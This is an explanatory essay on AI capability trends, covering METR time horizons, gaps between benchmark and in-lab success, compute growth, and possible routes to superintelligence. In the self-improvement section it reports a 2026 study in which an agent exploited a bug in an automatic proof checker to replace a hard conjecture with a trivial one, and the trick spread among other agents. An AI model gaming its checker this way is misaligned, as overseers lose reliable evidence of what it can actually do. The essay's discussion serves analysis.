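AI progress on long projects is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Researchers gave 170 tasks to both people and AI agents, and recorded how long the successful people took and how often each agent succeeded. For each agent, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls from nearly 100 percent on short tasks to nearly zero on long ones. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, though the agent may need only minutes.

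A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they take a person. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about five hours. METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task lengths are doubling about every 3.6 months.

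These figures are rough because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) later noted that none took over 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

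The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

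However, multiplying the length of tasks AI can do by the same factor is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked. This matters less for the newest models, which passed that range some time ago.

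### Real work is harder than the tests

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents complete the work that its researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

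These rates are far below what METR's results suggest. In METR's original study, agents' horizons at 80 percent reliability were about a fifth as long as at 50 percent. If that ratio still holds, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 91 percent of the shorter tasks and 84 percent of the longer ones. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's October figures gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours at 50 percent reliability.

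The two sets of tasks differ in ways that could explain this. METR needs tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on knowledge that the agent lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that computer-graded tests are biased toward clearly defined work. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For September's leading models, the projection was 26.7 hours, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 for Google's.

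How much this delays machines depends on whether the internal horizon is growing as fast as METR's. By the same rough fit, OpenAI's 50 percent horizon was about 50 minutes in March and grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the difference between 2.2 hours and 40 hours amounts to less than two years of growth. But the fit suggests the horizon at 80 percent reliability grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes, and Naam also finds slow growth at that level. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

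An agent may also fail for reasons other than lack of ability. If one request in five is impossible as written, no agent can complete more than 80 percent. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is far ahead of both companies. OpenAI adds that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures understate progress if the researchers now give agents harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to pick suitable tasks.

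### Original research

AI agents' success depends as much on the kind of task as on its length. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to watch training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of requests to write the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

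METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

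Still, the gap is wider in some parts of research than in others. AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, as Genewein and colleagues report, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In both cases, somebody had already stated the question and the measure of success. Agents do worse when they have to decide which questions are worth asking or whether an answer is good.

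The way developers train agents is a plausible explanation for this pattern. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. It works well when a computer can check the result in seconds, as with a program or a proof, and badly when the score is vague or takes years to arrive, as with the choice of a research direction. If this explanation is right, AI improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test, so test results will tend to make the remaining gaps look smaller than they are.

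### Reasons to expect short gaps

Once machines reach human level at a task, they may pass it quickly. Progress was slower in chess, where a program called Mac Hack beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, but no program beat the world champion until Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov 30 years later. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional in an even match in October 2015. By January 2017, 15 months later, a newer version had won 60 games in a row against top players.

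Part of this contrast comes from the choice of starting point, since Go programs had spent decades rising through the amateur ranks before 2015. Measured from the first win over a top-class player, chess took about nine years, starting with the defeat of the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, which is still seven times as long as Go. AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. It reached a silver-medal score in a contest for secondary-school students in July 2024 and solved the Navier–Stokes problem 26 months later.

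However, a program learning Go or formal mathematics can practice without limit and have its attempts scored reliably. These examples are good evidence that gaps close fast under those conditions, but weaker evidence that they will close fast in tasks like managing a team or choosing a research question.

Yudkowsky and Soares think progress could also speed up suddenly. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they compare AI with a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.99 times the size of the one before, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If the factor is 1.01, they will grow to about 21 billion, even though the individual collisions work the same way.

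They think the contrast between chimpanzees and people points to such a threshold. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but the gap in achievement opened quickly by the standards of evolution. An AI might also cross a threshold if, for example, its developers fixed its long-term memory and its other abilities were already good enough.

The comparison shows that smooth growth can have abrupt effects, but not that an abrupt change is near. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the thresholds are. They also note that AI had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so the thresholds that mattered for people may not matter for machines. Increasing size alone has not closed the gaps so far. By an unofficial estimate, GPT-4 had about a thousand times as many weights as GPT-2, which came out four years earlier, but it still lacked abilities that every office worker has.

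AI research could supply the chain reaction if better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. Newsroom America describes a METR study, published in early November with heavy redactions, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed, so outsiders can't check the figure. At OpenAI, the median researcher in a survey would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep its coding agents. If output depended only on staff, each remaining person would get about 1.7 times as much done with the agents as without them. This figure rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but it is in the same range as the METR estimate.

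### Tenfold growth in computing

Another reason to expect short gaps is the growth of *effective compute*, which combines the amount of hardware with how well programs use it. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends:

- Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before.
- Companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on it.
- Better algorithms do the same work with about a third of the computing.

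Multiplying these factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Genewein and colleagues call the tenfold figure conservative because some estimates put the gain from algorithms alone at sixfold a year.

The spending trend looks the least likely to last. If the world spent half a trillion dollars on AI hardware this year and that amount kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $120 trillion in six years, roughly the world economy's current annual output. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or about three-million-fold in a decade.

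Falling costs would change what AI can do in practice, even without any new abilities. If the cost of a fixed task keeps falling fourfold a year, a job that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. By then, a student could run a job that a government or a large company might run only once today.

It is harder to say how much more capable the best systems would become. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing, tenfold yearly growth in computing adds one step a year, so progress is steady rather than explosive. If ability grows in proportion to computing, it grows tenfold a year too. Genewein and colleagues think anything between these two cases is possible.

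### Reasons to expect long gaps

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, because people find the easy ideas first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the same happens in AI, constant research effort will bring slower and slower progress.

Genewein and colleagues answer that AI could supply the extra effort. Training 18 times as many human scientists takes decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI scientists for the same money after about 15 months. With 4.5-fold growth, it would take just under two years. This assumes that AI scientists can already do the job, and METR's tests of judgment suggest that they can't yet do all of it.

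Artificial researchers would also have to wait for experiments. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so testing an idea eventually requires training a large model, which can take months however fast the researchers think.

Training data could also run short. Models consume text faster than people write it, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that good text will run out later this decade. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. Developers can avoid this by generating many answers and keeping only those that pass a check, or by training agents in simulations. Both methods work best where a check or an accurate simulator exists, so they may help least with the gaps that are already hardest to close.

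The last few tasks can also hold up everything else. By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a tenth of a project at their old speed, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Unreliability can hold up long projects too. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't repair its errors, has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps. To have a 90 percent chance, it can fail no more than about once in a thousand steps.

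On the other hand, a bottleneck attracts effort. When people do only a tenth of the work but account for nearly all of the delay, a company gains a great deal by automating that tenth.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. Hospitals and courts will be slower still to hand decisions over to AI when mistakes can kill or imprison people.

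This is a strong argument about how fast AI will change the economy, but a weaker one about how long machines will remain behind people, because a machine could become superhuman in a laboratory long before any hospital used it. AI companies have also been quick to adopt AI in their own research, the use that matters most for further progress. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the company's list prices, 62 percent more than in September.

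Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will pull far ahead at everything. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the best possible performance. The 2026 forecasting results fit this prediction so far, since machines have matched top human forecasters without clearly passing them. But machines improved quickly to reach that level, and the next year or two should show whether they stop there. Newsroom America quotes Kapoor as unsurprised that METR's models fell short on open-ended tasks.

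### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a machine at about the median human level. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and these can run in parallel and reinforce one another.

The most familiar approach is to keep scaling, with larger models, more data and more computing. If current trends last until the end of the decade, effective compute will be about a thousand times what it is now. Scaling is limited by money, data and the difficulty of moving information around. As models grow, chips spend more time waiting for numbers from memory or from other chips, so each added chip contributes less. More computing also helps little if a program searches blindly. Chess engines became strong because they learned which moves to ignore, and somebody has to find the equivalent for other problems.

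Another route is a *new paradigm*, a way of building AI that differs from today's. Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that current methods, without additions, won't reach even AGI. Many researchers are working on the missing parts, such as learning after training, and may add them one at a time. A complete change of approach would be almost impossible to predict.

A new approach might be necessary because of what Genewein and colleagues call the *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, so they inherit concepts such as force and cause that people took centuries to work out. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on the same amount of text, all of it written with only the knowledge available before Newton. They judge it highly improbable, without experimental evidence, that such a model could reason its way to relativity. The proofs of 2026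 don't settle the matter, because a system can prove a very hard theorem using concepts that mathematicians already had. If the barrier is real, machines will have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the world, at the pace of ordinary science.

Superintelligence could also come from a collective. Even if each machine stayed at human level, millions of them together might outdo any human organization, just as a company can build an airliner that no employee could build alone. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers the world has the capacity to run could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 would become more than 15 million in three years. This route would get around the abstraction barrier if a large enough group could make up for what each member lacks. The obstacles are coordination and the similarity of the machines.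 Human teams gain much of their strength from members who know different things, and nobody yet knows how much a group of near-identical models gains from its size. False ideas can also spread quickly through such a group.

The last route is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways this could work, each with a parallel in human history. Machines could rewrite their own designs, which would resemble genetic evolution but be much faster. They could produce proofs, tools and training data that later machines learn from, as people do with books. Or they could specialize, and use the time and computing they save to support more specialists.

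Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose AI takes a year to double in ability, and each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, though a shortage of energy, chips or data would intervene first. If each doubling instead takes 20 percent longer than the last, the tenth alone takes more than five years. A single doubling would not be enough to distinguish the two cases, and even after several, other changes can easily hide the difference.

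Self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new version is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study of agents that had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, though some agents protested, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott. A self-improving system with a faulty test could get better at exploiting its flaws without becoming more capable. The problem becomes harder above human level, where people can't easily check the answers themselves.

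People could also deliberately obstruct all four routes. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. A serious accident could build support for such measures. Genewein and colleagues think competition between companies and countries strongly discourages slowing down, because whoever slows down alone may fall behind.

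### Forecasts and their record

If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then by mid-2028 AI will have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. If the horizon instead starts at the 2.2 hours that fit OpenAI's internal figures and doubles every five months, the date moves to the end of 2030. A machine could reach this milestone in software and still lag at judgment or physical work, so neither date is a forecast for superintelligence.

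OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived within two to five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. Genewein and colleagues give no date, saying only that nobody can rule out further acceleration, or a plateau by the end of the decade.

Even people who study AI progress have underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She guessed 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 60 percent chance that the figure would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March she already thought this forecast was much too conservative. By November the newest models had reached about a work week, at the top of her range, and horizons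 were doubling more than three times a year instead of a little less than twice. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

This miss is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI is about to slow down. It doesn't justify moving every date earlier, because it concerns software tasks whose results METR can grade. On reliability in real work, Naam finds that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, erred in the other direction. At 80 percent success, its horizons were more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google.

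Earlier forecasters were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. His program dealt with problems that had exact rules and answers a computer could check. In 1985 machines still could not tell a cat from a dog in a photograph or hold a conversation, and nobody in the 1960s had a good way to measure how far off those abilities were.
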